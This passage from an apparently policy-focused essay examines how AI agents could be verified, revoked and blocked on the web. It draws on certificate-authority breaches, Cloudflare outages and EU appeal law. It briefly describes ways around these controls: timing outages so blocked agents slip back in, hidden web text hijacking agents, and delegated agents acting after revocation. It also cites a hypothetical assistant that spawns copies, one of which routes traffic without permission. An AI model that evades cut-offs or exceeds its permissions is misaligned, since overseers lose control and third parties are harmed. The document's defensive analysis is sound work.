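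DigiNotar discovered the attack on 19 July, but the public learned of it only 40 days later, on 28 August, when a Gmail user in Iran posted a warning that Chrome had shown him. Chrome made an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites, so it did not rely on DigiNotar alone. Requests about the false certificate did not rise sharply until 4 August, so an immediate announcement would have given browser makers 16 days to act before the worst of the interception.

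### The cost of withdrawing trust

DigiNotar also issued certificates for Dutch government services and for electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones. According to Securelist, browser makers at first blocked only its non-government certificates. Then Fox-IT found that the intruder had also breached the server that issued the government certificates. The interior minister held an emergency press conference in the middle of the night on 2 September (van der Meulen, 2013, *DigiNotar*). The government withdrew its trust in all of the company's certificates, and a court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September.

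Fox-IT had no proof that the intruder had forged any government certificate. But it found two serial numbers on the server that matched no trusted certificate, and the intruder could have made forgeries almost identical to genuine certificates, so industry standards required DigiNotar to revoke all the government certificates. The lawyers, notaries and ministries that relied on them had done nothing wrong, but nobody could tell their certificates from possible fakes.

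The government's certificates were not revoked until 28 September, 25 days after the state had publicly disowned them. Most of the remaining certificates were revoked on 1 November, but not those used for the tax administration, which took extra precautions and accepted the remaining risk. Websites that depended on purchases by AI agents would face similar pressure to keep accepting credentials from an authority they knew was compromised.

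van der Meulen called the episode the first digital disaster in the Netherlands and blamed weak oversight, too little attention to security and the lack of an effective plan for limiting the damage. The security failures were basic. Prins found that one username and password gave access to all the certificate servers, and that the password was easy to guess by brute force.

Browser makers can now respond to a compromised certificate authority within hours. On 17 October 2026, a researcher reported that eight certificate authorities run by eMudhra, an Indian company, had unsafe private keys. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) explains that eMudhra had generated the keys with almost no randomness, so outsiders could easily work them out. According to Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*, Mozilla,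 which makes Firefox, received the report at 20:06 UTC and had blocked the certificates by 22:59. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) says Chrome users did not need to update or restart their browsers to be protected.

Other software was slower. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a public notice about the incident, reports that Apple blocked the certificates on 19 October and Microsoft on the 20th, and that many other programs ignore revocation information and stay exposed until someone updates them. It lists the programming language Go and the Linux system Ubuntu among the software that needs an update. Agents and the servers that check them often run on such software, so a revocation that protects browser users may not protect those agents and servers.

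Agents that sign their requests with Web Bot Auth also depend on certificate authorities, because a site downloads the operator's key directory over a connection secured by an ordinary website certificate. Someone who had a false certificate for the operator's domain and could redirect the site's connection could supply a false directory and pass off their own agent as the operator's. Redirecting connections is harder to do to a large company's servers than to home internet users in one country.

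### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's bot detection scores every request for how likely it is to be automated, and customers use the scores to decide what to block. The scoring model reads a file listing the traits of a request that it should consider. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every few minutes and sends it to its whole network, so that it can respond quickly to new kinds of bot. The post-mortem that Cloudflare (2025) published the same day explains how the file stopped traffic:

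1. At 11:05 UTC engineers changed the permissions on a database. The query that builds the file could now see an underlying set of tables as well as the usual one, so it listed traits more than once.
2. The model normally used about 60 traits, and the software that read the file had reserved memory for 200. The faulty file went over that limit.
3. On the newer version of Cloudflare's proxy, nothing handled the resulting error. The proxy crashed, and visitors saw an error page.
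4. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, which marks it as a bot. Sites with rules against bots turned away large numbers of real visitors, while sites that made no use of the score were unaffected.

The failures began at about 11:20. At first the database produced a good file on some runs and a bad one on others, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, went down by coincidence. They stopped the bad file at 14:24 and replaced it with an old one. Most traffic was flowing by 14:30, a little over three hours after the trouble started, and everything was back to normal at 17:06. (In a later post the company put the main failure at about two hours and ten minutes.)

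The outage also made it harder for people to respond. Cloudflare's login page uses Turnstile, its own test for whether a visitor is human, and Turnstile had failed too. Most customers who were not already logged in therefore couldn't change their settings to route around the problem. Cloudflare acknowledged in *Code Orange* (2025) that its security systems had kept its own staff from tools they needed. An operator might similarly be unable to revoke a stolen agent credential if it had to log in through a broken identity service to do so.

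Some companies bypassed Cloudflare during the outage, at some risk. Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for them to ask afterwards, including who had approved emergency routing changes and whether those changes had become permanent. If an agent verifier failed for three hours, shops might likewise turn off the check to keep selling and forget to turn it back on.

### Outages since

Cloudflare's network failed again on 5 December 2025, in an outage that lasted about 25 minutes and affected 28 per cent of its web traffic. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers were trying to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. An internal testing tool couldn't handle their change, so they turned the tool off with a kill switch. They had used the switch safely before, but never on this type of rule, and it triggered a bug that had gone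 unnoticed for years. A switch for cutting off agents could similarly work well for years and fail in the first unusual emergency.

In both outages, a faulty change reached the whole network within seconds. Cloudflare concluded that it rarely needed that speed. By May 2026 it was releasing most internal changes gradually, watching for errors and reversing bad changes automatically. It had also begun dividing its services into independent copies for different groups of customers. But the repairs also carried risks. Cloudflare (2026) traced another outage, on 20 February 2026, to a change meant to automate the removal of customers' address ranges, which the company considered risky to do by hand.

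Login services have had failures too. In November 2026, outages.live's *Auth0* (2026) recorded a partial US outage at Auth0, an identity service. It affected both people's logins and "machine to machine" authentication, which lets one program prove its identity to another. Five days later, WorkOS's *Elevated latency and errors for AuthKit and User Management API* (2026) reported problems with the company's login service. These services mostly handle people and ordinary software, so they are only a rough guide to how a dedicated agent registry would perform.

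A failure at Okta on 9 November was more contained. The notice in outages.live's *Okta* (2026) covered only "Cell OK6", one of Okta's customer groups. Sign-in failed for organisations in that cell, and their employees could also lose access to other applications they signed in to through Okta.

### One authority or ten

If one authority verified every agent and worked 99.95 per cent of the time, it would be down for about 4.4 hours a year (0.0005 × 8,760 hours), and every agent would stop during those hours. Cloudflare's two outages in late 2025 lasted a total of about three and a half hours, so that much downtime is plausible for a well-run company.

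If ten equally reliable authorities each verified a tenth of the agents and failed independently, each agent would still lose 4.4 hours a year on average. At least one authority would be down for about 44 hours a year, but each failure would stop only a tenth of the agents. Two or more would be down together for about six minutes a year, and half or more for less than a millionth of a second, so a general stop would almost never happen.

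This result assumes that the authorities fail independently. If a tenth of each authority's downtime comes from a cloud host that all ten use, all ten stop together for a tenth of 4.4 hours, or 26 minutes, a year.

| Arrangement | Hours lost per agent each year | Time with any authority down | Time with every agent stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One authority | 4.4 | 4.4 hours | 4.4 hours |
| Ten, fully independent | 4.4 | about 44 hours | almost none |
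| Ten, with a tenth of downtime shared | 4.4 | about 40 hours | 26 minutes |
| Ten, with all downtime shared | 4.4 | 4.4 hours | 4.4 hours |

Which row of the table applies matters to everyone else, even if a user whose agent fails for an hour may not care. If a tenth of shopping agents stop, shops lose some orders and people can switch to another agent. If all of them stop, people have no other agent to switch to, and the backlog may overload the authority when it returns. Cloudflare's login page failed for a second time on 18 November partly because so many people were trying to log back in.

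Shared software can be as dangerous as a shared host. On 12 November 2026 a hidden defect in Windows disabled many of the servers that handle Microsoft's email service. According to Microsoft (2026), the defect was triggered by high load from planned maintenance, traffic moved over from Teams and the busiest hours of the North American day. As servers failed, the service automatically moved their traffic to the remaining servers, which normally protects users but here added to the load that was causing the failures. Ten agent authorities running the same verification program could also fail together, even if they had different owners and were based in different countries.

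Dividing the work can also make a break-in more likely. If an intruder has a 1 per cent chance of taking over any given authority in a year, and websites accept credentials from ten authorities, the chance of at least one takeover is about 9.6 per cent. DigiNotar's intruder could impersonate Google because any authority could issue a certificate for any site. Ten agent authorities would be safer if websites accepted each one's credentials only for its own customers, because an intruder at one could not then impersonate the agents of the other nine.

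### Failing open and failing closed

If a site can't complete a check, it can fail open, which lets agents that were already cut off back in, or fail closed, which lets a fault in the verification system block legitimate agents.

A site that relies on a blocklist tends to admit everyone if the list is empty or out of reach, while a site that relies on an allowlist tends to refuse everyone if the list is missing. DigiNotar's status server worked like a blocklist. It answered "good" for any serial number not recorded as revoked, including those of forged certificates that appeared in no records at all. On 1 September 2011, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar changed the server to approve only certificates known to be valid. This blocked the unknown forgeries at once, but it would also have blocked any genuine certificate missing from the records.

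In the harm model, failing closed blocks a large amount of useful work. If an outage lasts 190 minutes, about as long as the main part of Cloudflare's, and one dangerous agent performs 100 harmful actions a minute, failing open allows 19,000 harmful actions. If the same switch covers 10,000 honest agents that each perform ten useful actions a minute, failing closed prevents 19 million useful actions. With these figures, failing closed is worthwhile only if a harmful action does at least a thousand times as much damage as a useful action does good.

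That could easily be true of emptying a bank account but not of reading a product page. A site could therefore let unverified agents read during an outage but refuse payments and password changes. Cloudflare also considered its services one by one. It decided to let requests through if its bot scoring fails, because losing the scores for a while is better than taking down the site. For some services, it has said, customers will probably be able to choose whether requests get through during a failure.

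Cloudflare now first tries a third option, which it calls "fail stale". If a new file is unreadable, the network keeps using the last good one. For an agent blocklist, this would keep existing blocks in force without cutting off agents that nobody had accused. But new revocations would not arrive, so an agent that became dangerous during the outage could keep operating until the list was working again.

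Failing open is riskier if somebody causes the outage on purpose. A dangerous agent is unlikely to be active during any particular accidental outage, but an attacker can time an outage for when one is. The operator of a blocked agent could flood the verifier with traffic and send the agent back in while sites can't check it. Someone who controls the victim's connection, as the attackers in Iran seem to have done, may only need to block the victim's queries to the verifier. The 2013 attack on Spamhaus did not stop its blocklist, but if it had, mail servers that accept messages when a lookup fails would have let listed spammers through.

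Where sites fail closed, the same flood of traffic blocks honest agents. An extortionist could demand money to end it, or a company could use it against a rival whose agents rely on a different verifier. Attackers can learn how a site fails by watching it during an ordinary outage. The only lasting protection against both kinds of attack is a verifier that is hard to take offline, combined with sites that keep recent copies of its responses.

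### Stealing the power to revoke

An intruder who took over an authority could not only forge credentials for their own agent but also revoke the credentials of other people's agents. An online shop, for example, might have a rival's buying agents revoked on the morning of a sale. The rival's customers would see only that their agent had failed a security check, and the sale might be over by the time the rival proved the revocation false.

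DigiNotar's intruder could probably have revoked every honest customer's certificate. DigiNotar's servers automatically published lists of revoked certificates and had to sign them with the authority's private keys, so the keys were active on a system where the intruder had full administrator rights. The attack was aimed at spying on people in Iran, but someone with the same access and a different aim might have signed a list that revoked all of those certificates. Prins describes revocation as irreversible, so each customer would have had to get a new certificate instead of waiting for DigiNotar to correct the list.

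Someone who stole an operator's private key could cut off its agents without breaking into the authority. The researcher who reported eMudhra's keys proved that they were unsafe by using each one to sign the message "We have a problem here - Wayne". The thief could anonymously give the authority the same proof, and the authority would be right to follow its rules and revoke the key. This would stop all the agents that used the key until the operator had issued a new one and websites had begun to accept it.

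Several precautions would limit the damage if an attacker stole an authority's power to revoke credentials. The authority could keep the key that signs revocations separate from the one that signs credentials, so that a single break-in would not expose both. It could warn an operator through another channel whenever it revokes one of the operator's keys. It could also require several independent parties to approve a revocation before it takes effect.

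Gradual release, Cloudflare's remedy for bad configuration files, is harder to apply to revocation. If a revocation reaches a tenth of websites in its first hour, a dangerous agent can still use the other nine tenths. An authority could make the delay depend on the number of agents affected, cutting off a single agent immediately but releasing an order against ten thousand in stages and halting it if complaints came in.

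Google treated eMudhra in roughly this way. Chrome immediately blocked the eight keys known to be unsafe. Google later announced a gentler measure for another eMudhra authority, whose keys it only had reason to doubt. Chrome would stop trusting that authority's certificates if they were first logged after 16 November 2026, but would keep trusting older ones. eMudhra (2026) had by then announced that it was leaving the global website-certificate business, and the later cut-off date gave its customers time to find another supplier.

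A rule based on size would protect large operators better than small ones. An order to revoke ten thousand agents would trigger the delay, but an order to revoke a start-up's only agent would take effect immediately and look like any other safety measure.

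## Notice, reasons and appeal for a blocked agent

A start-up whose only agent stops working needs to know if somebody has blocked it and have a way to show that the block is a mistake. Many blocks could be mistakes even if the check is very accurate, because dangerous agents are probably a tiny share of all agents.

### Why most blocked agents could be harmless

In an example with invented figures, 100 of a million agents are dangerous. A check catches 99 per cent of the dangerous agents and wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of the rest. It blocks 99 dangerous agents and about 1,000 harmless ones (0.001 × 999,900), so about 91 per cent of the agents it blocks are harmless.

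The result depends heavily on how many agents are dangerous, which nobody knows.

| Dangerous agents in a million | Dangerous agents blocked | Harmless agents blocked | Harmless share of those blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | about 1,000 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 999 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 990 | 9% |

It might be worth blocking 1,000 harmless agents to stop 99 that empty bank accounts. But in the first row, a block is weak evidence that an agent did anything wrong, and anyone who treats it as proof will usually be wrong.

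If its errors were independent of the first check's, a second check with the same accuracy would confirm the blocks on 98 of the 99 dangerous agents and on only about one harmless agent. But a reviewer who reads the same logs with the same software will mostly repeat the first check's mistakes. The second check therefore needs new evidence, which the operator often has.

A check can also detect real abuse but blame the wrong agent. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical user in 2030 who lets an AI assistant improve a slow home internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' agents, and one of them routes traffic through a defence contractor's network without permission. When the FBI calls three months later, some of the agents no longer exist and nobody will admit to running the one that approved the route.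 According to the paper, penalising the wrong AI doesn't deter the one responsible.

### Who loses when an agent is blocked

When an agent is blocked, the operator loses income and perhaps reputation. The agent's users are left with a task undone or half done, and may see only an error message. The website loses a visit it may have wanted. If its network provider made the decision, the site may never learn that a potential customer tried to visit.

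Often, the party most harmed by a block has the weakest right to complain about it. A shop has a contract with its network provider but may not notice the missing orders. The agent's operator notices quickly but usually has no contract with the provider, and the users have a contract only with the operator. Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) announced tools that let site owners see and control visits by personal agents. A shop that checks these tools may discover that it is turning customers away.

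An appeal also affects potential victims, because lifting a correct block exposes them to harm. They usually won't know about it, so the reviewer should hear from whoever reported the agent as well as from its operator.

### Five protections

An emergency block stops serious harm that is happening or about to happen, and nothing should have to come before it. A lasting block keeps an agent out after there has been time to investigate. It can wait for a fair procedure because an emergency block can stay in place meanwhile if the danger is real.

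| Protection | What the operator gets | After an emergency block | For a lasting block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Word that a block exists, who ordered it, what it covers and when it ends | Within minutes | Beforehand |
| Reasons | The rule and the conduct that broke it, in enough detail to investigate | Within hours | Beforehand |
| A chance to answer | A way to send evidence or report a repair | As soon as the reasons arrive | Beforehand |
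| Review by someone else | A decision by a person who did not order the block and can lift it | Before the deadline | Beforehand, if the operator objects |
| A deadline | A fixed time for the decision | Runs from the start of the block | Runs from the operator's answer |

Giving notice takes almost no effort, because the software that blocks an agent can send a message at the same moment. The deadline matters most, because without one an emergency block can become permanent if nobody returns to it. If a block lapses after 24 hours unless a reviewer renews it in writing, the honest agent in the harm model loses at most 12,960 actions at 90% coverage, a third of its three-day loss. Renewal is necessary so that a dangerous agent doesn't regain access just because the reviewers were busy.

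Older systems offer some of these protections. BotBase gives rejected applicants reasons, Spamhaus removes listings for free, and an acquirer must answer a merchant's questions about a MATCH entry within seven days. But in all three, the organisation that made the decision normally also hears the complaint.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act contains most of these protections, but mainly for people whose content a service has removed. A hosting service, which stores information for its customers, must explain its decision if it removes a customer's material or suspends an account over illegal or rule-breaking content. The explanation is due by the time the restriction takes effect, and it must give the facts behind the decision and disclose any use of automated tools.

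The Act adds duties for online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread their customers' material to the public. Unless they are small companies, platforms must let users complain free of charge for at least six months, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. Users can also take a dispute to a certified outside body, which normally has 90 days to decide. Its decision doesn't bind the platform.

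Most verification intermediaries fall outside these rules. The Act's introductory text classes reverse proxies, which receive traffic on a website's behalf, as caching services. It classes certificate authorities and domain registrars as "mere conduit" services, along with companies that only carry traffic. Providers of either kind of service don't have to give reasons. A network provider that filters a shop's visitors therefore owes a blocked agent's operator no explanation under the Act, although it would owe one to a customer whose website it hosted and then removed. Someone who publishes a blocklist of only their own judgements is probably not covered by the Act at all, because they neither carry nor store other people's information.

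The duty to give reasons also depends on whether someone has posted something. If an online marketplace deletes an agent's listings as fraudulent, the seller is entitled to reasons. The duty doesn't arise if the marketplace turns the agent away for loading pages too quickly, because the agent has posted nothing. An operator removed from a public directory of bots could plausibly argue that the directory was hosting the entry the operator had submitted, but a court would have to accept that argument.

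### The platform-to-business regulation

A 2019 EU regulation comes closer to separating emergency blocks from lasting ones. It covers services such as marketplaces and app stores, through which businesses sell to consumers. A service that suspends a business must give its reasons by the time the suspension starts. If it ends the relationship completely, it must normally give its reasons 30 days in advance. It can skip the 30 days if the law requires faster action or the business has repeatedly broken the rules.

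An operator could rely on the regulation if an app store removed its agent, but not if a network provider blocked it, because the operator doesn't sell anything through the provider. The regulation also wouldn't help a shopping agent blocked by a marketplace, because it protects sellers and the agent acts for the buyer.

The P2B Regulation was still in force in early December 2026, but the European Commission has proposed repealing it in the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The Commission argues that newer laws, including the Digital Services Act, largely cover the same ground, but they don't for a blocked agent, as the treatment of reverse proxies shows. The Commission would still have kept the rules on suspensions and complaints until the end of 2032 because other laws refer to them. Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*,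 notes that the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms, also uses the regulation's definitions.

A 21 May compromise text in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) would keep the articles on suspensions and internal complaints indefinitely, but delete those on outside mediation and lawsuits by business associations. A business would still get reasons for a suspension and a complaint procedure, but would lose the regulation's route to someone independent of the platform.

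National governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and that every line could change before the two sides reach a deal. EU leaders had asked for a deal by the end of 2026, but the two sides will probably miss that target.

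### Credit reports as a model for reputation scores

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act protects individuals, so it would not cover a company's agent. But lenders use credit reports much as websites might use Cloudflare's planned trust bands. One organisation collects information, and many others use it to decide whom to accept. Applied to agents, the Act's procedure would work like this:

1. A website that refuses an agent because of a score tells the operator who supplied the score. Lenders already have to name the company whose report led them to refuse someone.
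2. The operator asks the score's supplier for the information it holds and where that information came from.
3. If the operator disputes an entry, the supplier investigates without charge and passes the dispute to whoever reported the incident. Credit reporting companies normally have 30 days for this.
4. The supplier corrects or deletes anything that is wrong or that it can't verify. If the operator asks, it also tells recent users of the score.

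Step 1 would spare operators the trouble e360 had finding out who had used Spamhaus's list against it. Step 4 puts the burden of proof on the supplier, but a website that reports an agent may delete its logs within weeks. An attacker could wait for the evidence to disappear and then dispute the entry, so the supplier would need to save the relevant records when it accepted a report.

Thirty days is also much too slow for an agent. In the harm model, the honest agent would lose 388,800 actions during a thirty-day block at nine-tenths coverage, ten times as many as during a three-day block. A small operator might not survive a month-long block, though a mortgage applicant can sometimes wait that long.

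### Would these protections help attackers?

A scammer who is notified of a block knows to change identity, and one who is given reasons knows which behaviour to avoid next time. Software can also write appeals much faster than people can read them. Security staff therefore have good grounds for wanting to block agents silently and hear no appeals.

Protecting a site from scammers is a weak reason to withhold notice, because an agent whose requests keep failing already has good evidence that someone has blocked it. Silence helps only if the site pretends that nothing is wrong, for example by showing the agent false prices. An honest agent mistaken for a scammer would then pass the false prices to its user, which could be worse than a block.

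Giving reasons is more dangerous, and the EU laws make exceptions because of it. The Digital Services Act does not require a service to give reasons for removing deceptive bulk advertising, and the platform-to-business regulation lets a service withhold them when it expels a repeat offender. Those exceptions work when the service has identified the offender correctly, but a falsely accused operator is disputing that identification.

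A better solution is to describe what the agent did but not how the check detected it. A notice such as "Your agent tried 400 card numbers at this shop between 9:00 and 9:10" lets an operator search its records without giving a card thief new information. Similarly, US credit law lets people see what is in their file but generally doesn't require the company that keeps the file to disclose its risk scores.

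Sometimes the detection method is in dispute, as when Perplexity said Cloudflare had attributed another company's traffic to it. The blocker could then delay giving the full reasons until it had a replacement for the method. But if the delay has no limit, the operator may never get an answer, so a reviewer should see the full evidence immediately and decide how long secrecy is necessary.

Under confidential review, an operator can't correct errors it can't see. A reviewer could partly make up for this by testing the blocker's method on traffic whose source is known, including records from the operator. The reviewer would need technical skill and independence from the blocker, both of which cost money.

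Whether reviewers can keep up depends on the number of appeals. If all 1,099 blocked agents in the first example appeal once and each appeal takes an hour, one reviewer could hear them all in about 27 weeks, or a team of 27 could do it in about one week. If the 99 dangerous operators each send 1,000 automated appeals under different names, they add 99,000 hours of work.

Existing laws allow organisations to turn away abusive complainants. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform can temporarily stop handling complaints from someone who keeps filing plainly unfounded ones, but must warn them first. EU data protection law lets an organisation refuse plainly unfounded or excessive requests, or charge for them, but the organisation must show that they are abusive. The Council of the EU's May draft keeps that rule. These powers work well against one person who files many complaints, but not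 when the complaints come from many invented people.

A returnable deposit would make it expensive to file appeals in the names of invented people. At €50 each, those 99,000 appeals would put almost €5 million at risk. An honest operator with a 70 per cent chance of winning would lose €15 on average. Criminals might pay with stolen cards, though, and a hobbyist might give up a good appeal to avoid the risk. It would be fairer to make the first appeal free and charge a deposit for repeat appeals about the same block.

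That only works if the reviewer can tell who is appealing for the first time, so operators would have to identify themselves. Arbel and colleagues propose a legal form that would make this easier, the "A-corp", which is a company run by AIs but owned by identifiable humans. It can act legally only by presenting its own digital certificate. It could own property and be sued, so there would be somebody to notify and money for a deposit. Arbel and colleagues expect that voluntary adoption won't be enough, and they consider legal mandates. Someone could still pay a stranger to pose as the owner.

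Identifying themselves can also be risky for honest people. A reporter may not want a network provider to know which agent is hers. An outside reviewer could check her identity and confirm to the provider only that she is a real person who hasn't appealed before. The reviewer would then hold a sensitive list of names, which it should delete when the cases close.

Even a good reviewer will let some dangerous agents return. If reviewers restored 95 per cent of the harmless agents in the first example and 5 per cent of the dangerous ones, about 950 harmless agents and five dangerous ones would regain access. Reviewers could reduce the danger by restoring access in stages, starting with reading pages and adding payments later.

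### One abusive user among 50,000

In a hypothetical case, a shopping agent has 50,000 users, who together place 5,000 orders a day. At 9:00 one of them logs in to an online shop through the agent and starts testing stolen card numbers. By 9:10 he has tried 400. The shop's network provider then blocks the agent operator's key at every site it protects.

If the block lasts three days and covers all the shops these people use, it prevents 15,000 orders. With the five protections, the operator could instead get an automatic notice at 9:10 that identifies the key and the affected sites and gives an end time of 9:10 the next day. The reasons would follow within minutes, with the name of the shop and the exact times of the signed requests, so that the operator can find the customer who caused them.

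The operator suspends the user by 10:30 and sends the provider its record of what happened. A reviewer who did not order the block confirms that the attempts have stopped and lifts the block at noon. By then, the other users have lost about 600 orders. If the operator had not replied, the reviewer could have renewed the block and started the procedure for a lasting one.

In this case the notice also makes people safer, because only the operator knows which customer was behind the requests and can stop him from using the agent at other sites. A block without notice would have left him free to continue at any shop that uses another network provider.

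But the provider did not need to block everyone. Rijo reports that Cloudflare has set out an Intermediation Principle, under which users and websites should keep their usual relationship and responsibilities when an agent acts between them. A site should be able to hold an individual user accountable as if that user had visited directly. In the past, sites could block services that hid who their visitors were and ask people to turn those services off. Cloudflare argues that this will stop working once most traffic comes from agents.

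Cloudflare's hashed user ID puts the principle into practice. When someone logs in, Cloudflare's software turns the username into a code that stays the same for that account but differs on every website. Lee says in *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection* that Cloudflare doesn't store the username. Site owners can monitor, challenge or block an account. Lee argues that attackers can change IP addresses effortlessly, but that creating one believable account after another takes work.

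| Response | Who loses access | Where | What the abuser can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network provider blocks the agent's key | All 50,000 users | Every site behind that provider | Use another agent or an ordinary browser |
| The shop blocks the hashed ID | One account | That shop | Open a new account or go to another shop |
| The operator suspends the user | One customer | Every site, when using this agent | Use another agent |

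In the invented case, the shop should block the account immediately, which protects the shop without waiting for anyone else. The operator should suspend the user, which protects the other sites. Neither step affects the remaining 49,999 users.

The hashed ID needs a login, so it can't identify someone who pays as a guest or only reads pages. Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection* describes it as an optional feature in early access for large customers that pay for bot management, so a small shop may have only the cruder choice. Because every site has a different code for the same person, sites can't use the codes to build a shared blocklist of users. This protects privacy and makes function creep harder, but it also means that each block covers only one of the harm model's targets.

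The blocked account may also belong to someone whose password was stolen. Lee reports that 41 per cent of logins across Cloudflare's network used leaked credentials. Some of those logins came from people still using their own leaked passwords, but others came from thieves. The real owner of a hijacked account needs notice and a way to recover it, just as an operator does. EU data protection law gives people a right to human review of some fully automated decisions, but only those with legal or similarly significant effects, and losing one shop account may not qualify.

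Sometimes a site is right to block the whole agent. If hidden text on a popular website hijacks the agent, thousands of innocent users' copies may start to misbehave at once, and blocking their accounts one by one would be slow and unfair. One sign of a hijack is that many unrelated accounts show the same unusual behaviour within a short time. A dishonest operator could produce the same pattern by inventing users and blaming each in turn. A site should therefore count abuse per agent as well as per account, and ask the operator to explain if the agent's rate is far above that of ordinary visitors.

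## Whether distributed designs keep the safety benefit

Dividing the power to block agents would limit the damage from a mistaken block even before notice and appeal can help, because no single company could shut an agent out of most of the web. But a divided system protects people from dangerous agents only if it still blocks them quickly, covers most of the places where they could do harm, and usually identifies them correctly.

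Distributed designs can be compared with the central switch in the harm model. That switch took 41 minutes to cut an agent off from nine tenths of its targets, which reduced harmful actions over a day from 144,000 to about 18,100.

### Several registries, with each site choosing

Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) proposes that a registry be a simple text file of web addresses, each leading to an operator's key directory. Anyone can write one and share it on a public server or by email. A site can load several, perhaps one for search engines and another for academic research agents. Cloudflare says it wants to avoid locking in customers or small sites. Guerreiro, Meunier and Kirazci (2025) noted in *Registry*, a presentation to the IETF, that sites using a list have to trust its maintainer. The proposal is still a draft, which Guerreiro (2026) revised in October.

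The format is poorly suited to cutting off agents. It has no field for recording that an operator is suspended, or why. A maintainer can only delete the operator's line, and a site doesn't get the change until it next loads the file. Even then, the agent loses access only if the site refuses unlisted agents.

A site that loads several lists also needs a rule for combining them. If it admits any agent on at least one of five lists, all five maintainers must remove a dangerous agent from their lists to keep it out. If it requires agents to be on all five, one mistaken maintainer can shut out an honest agent.

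With separate registries, each removal also covers fewer sites. Suppose five registries each serve a fifth of sites, and only one removes a dangerous agent. In the harm model, covering so few sites prevents little of the harm. A mistaken removal by one registry also does less damage, because the honest agent keeps four fifths of its sites.

Coverage would improve if all the registries copied one source, but they would no longer be independent. This has happened with root stores, the lists of certificate authorities that browsers and other software trust. *Tracing Your Roots* (Ma, Austgen and colleagues, 2021) covers root stores from many browsers, operating systems and programming tools. According to its abstract, nearly all of them derive from three, maintained by Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla. Android and the Linux systems in the study based their lists on Mozilla's, but were lax about updating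 them and often customised them in questionable ways.

A market with many lists can still leave a few organisations making the decisions, and those decisions take effect slowly when other lists are slow to copy them. If fifty agent registries copied one another, an operator removed from all of them might not know which one made the original decision.

### Credentials that expire quickly

An issuer can also give agents credentials that last only minutes or hours. The issuer can then cut off an agent by refusing to renew its credential. Sites don't need a blocklist, because an expired credential fails the ordinary check.

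An agent that has lost its authorisation can keep acting until its current credential expires, so a fast agent can do a lot of harm in a short time. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) simulated an agent that performs 100 operations per tick, a unit of simulated time, and counted how many it completed after losing its authorisation.

| How the cut-off works | Unauthorised operations |
|---|---|
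| The credential expires after 60 ticks | 6,000 |
| The service checks the credential's status when the agent uses it | 2,400 |
| The issuer immediately notifies every service, which takes five ticks | 500 |
| The credential allows only 50 operations | 50 |

The results follow almost directly from the simulation's assumptions, so they illustrate the designs but don't test them in practice. Still, they show the advantage of limiting how many times a credential can be used instead of how long it lasts, since a faster agent reaches the limit sooner but gets no extra uses. South (2025) recommends use limits for the same reason in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards. But the limit applies to each credential, so an agent with many credentials could do more.

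Credential expiry also helps only once the issuer decides to act. If it decides after 41 minutes and credentials last an hour, the agent may keep going for 101 minutes and perform about 23,500 harmful actions. With five-minute credentials, it may perform about 18,500, close to the number with the central switch.

But very short credential lifetimes make agents depend heavily on the issuer. A million agents with five-minute credentials would need more than 3,000 renewals a second. If the issuer were down for 190 minutes, all of them would stop within the first five minutes. With day-long credentials, only about 13 per cent would expire during the outage.

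Refusing renewal is also less visible than revocation. Unless the issuer must record and explain refusals, an operator may see only an error and assume the system is broken.

Agents also lack an issuer that most sites would trust. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) write in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that the standards for decentralised credentials are mature but that nobody has the standing or funding to issue such credentials widely. They contrast this with Let's Encrypt, which became nearly universal by giving websites free certificates automatically. They add that decentralised systems have no reliable way to tell everyone who might check a credential that it has been revoked. The usual substitute is to make credentials expire quickly, but this works badly for long-running agents.

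Better technology won't supply a trusted issuer. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which agents control their own identifiers and prove their current state when challenged. The system responded within seconds on a test network, but its security analysis assumes the issuer behaves correctly.

### When agents delegate to other agents

Suppose a user lets a travel agent spend money, and the travel agent authorises a separate hotel agent to book a room. Some credentials let the travel agent do this by creating a narrower copy of its own credential, without contacting the issuer. This is fast and needs no central server. But if the user later withdraws the travel agent's permission, the hotel agent's copy may still work. South calls this problem "largely unsolved".

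Several partial solutions exist, each with a cost:

- A central server can issue every narrower credential. This makes revocation simpler, but adds delay and creates another possible chokepoint.
- A site can check every credential in the chain back to the original. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) notes that the delay then grows with the length of the chain.
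- The hotel agent's credential can lapse unless the travel agent keeps proving that it is still active. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes such "heartbeat" credentials, which limit how long a cut-off agent's helpers can continue.

Even revoking every credential may not stop all of an agent's work, because a job already waiting in another company's queue can still go ahead, as Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*. In the travel example, the hotel could still complete the booking after the user had cancelled the task, revoked the credential and seen the travel agent shut down.

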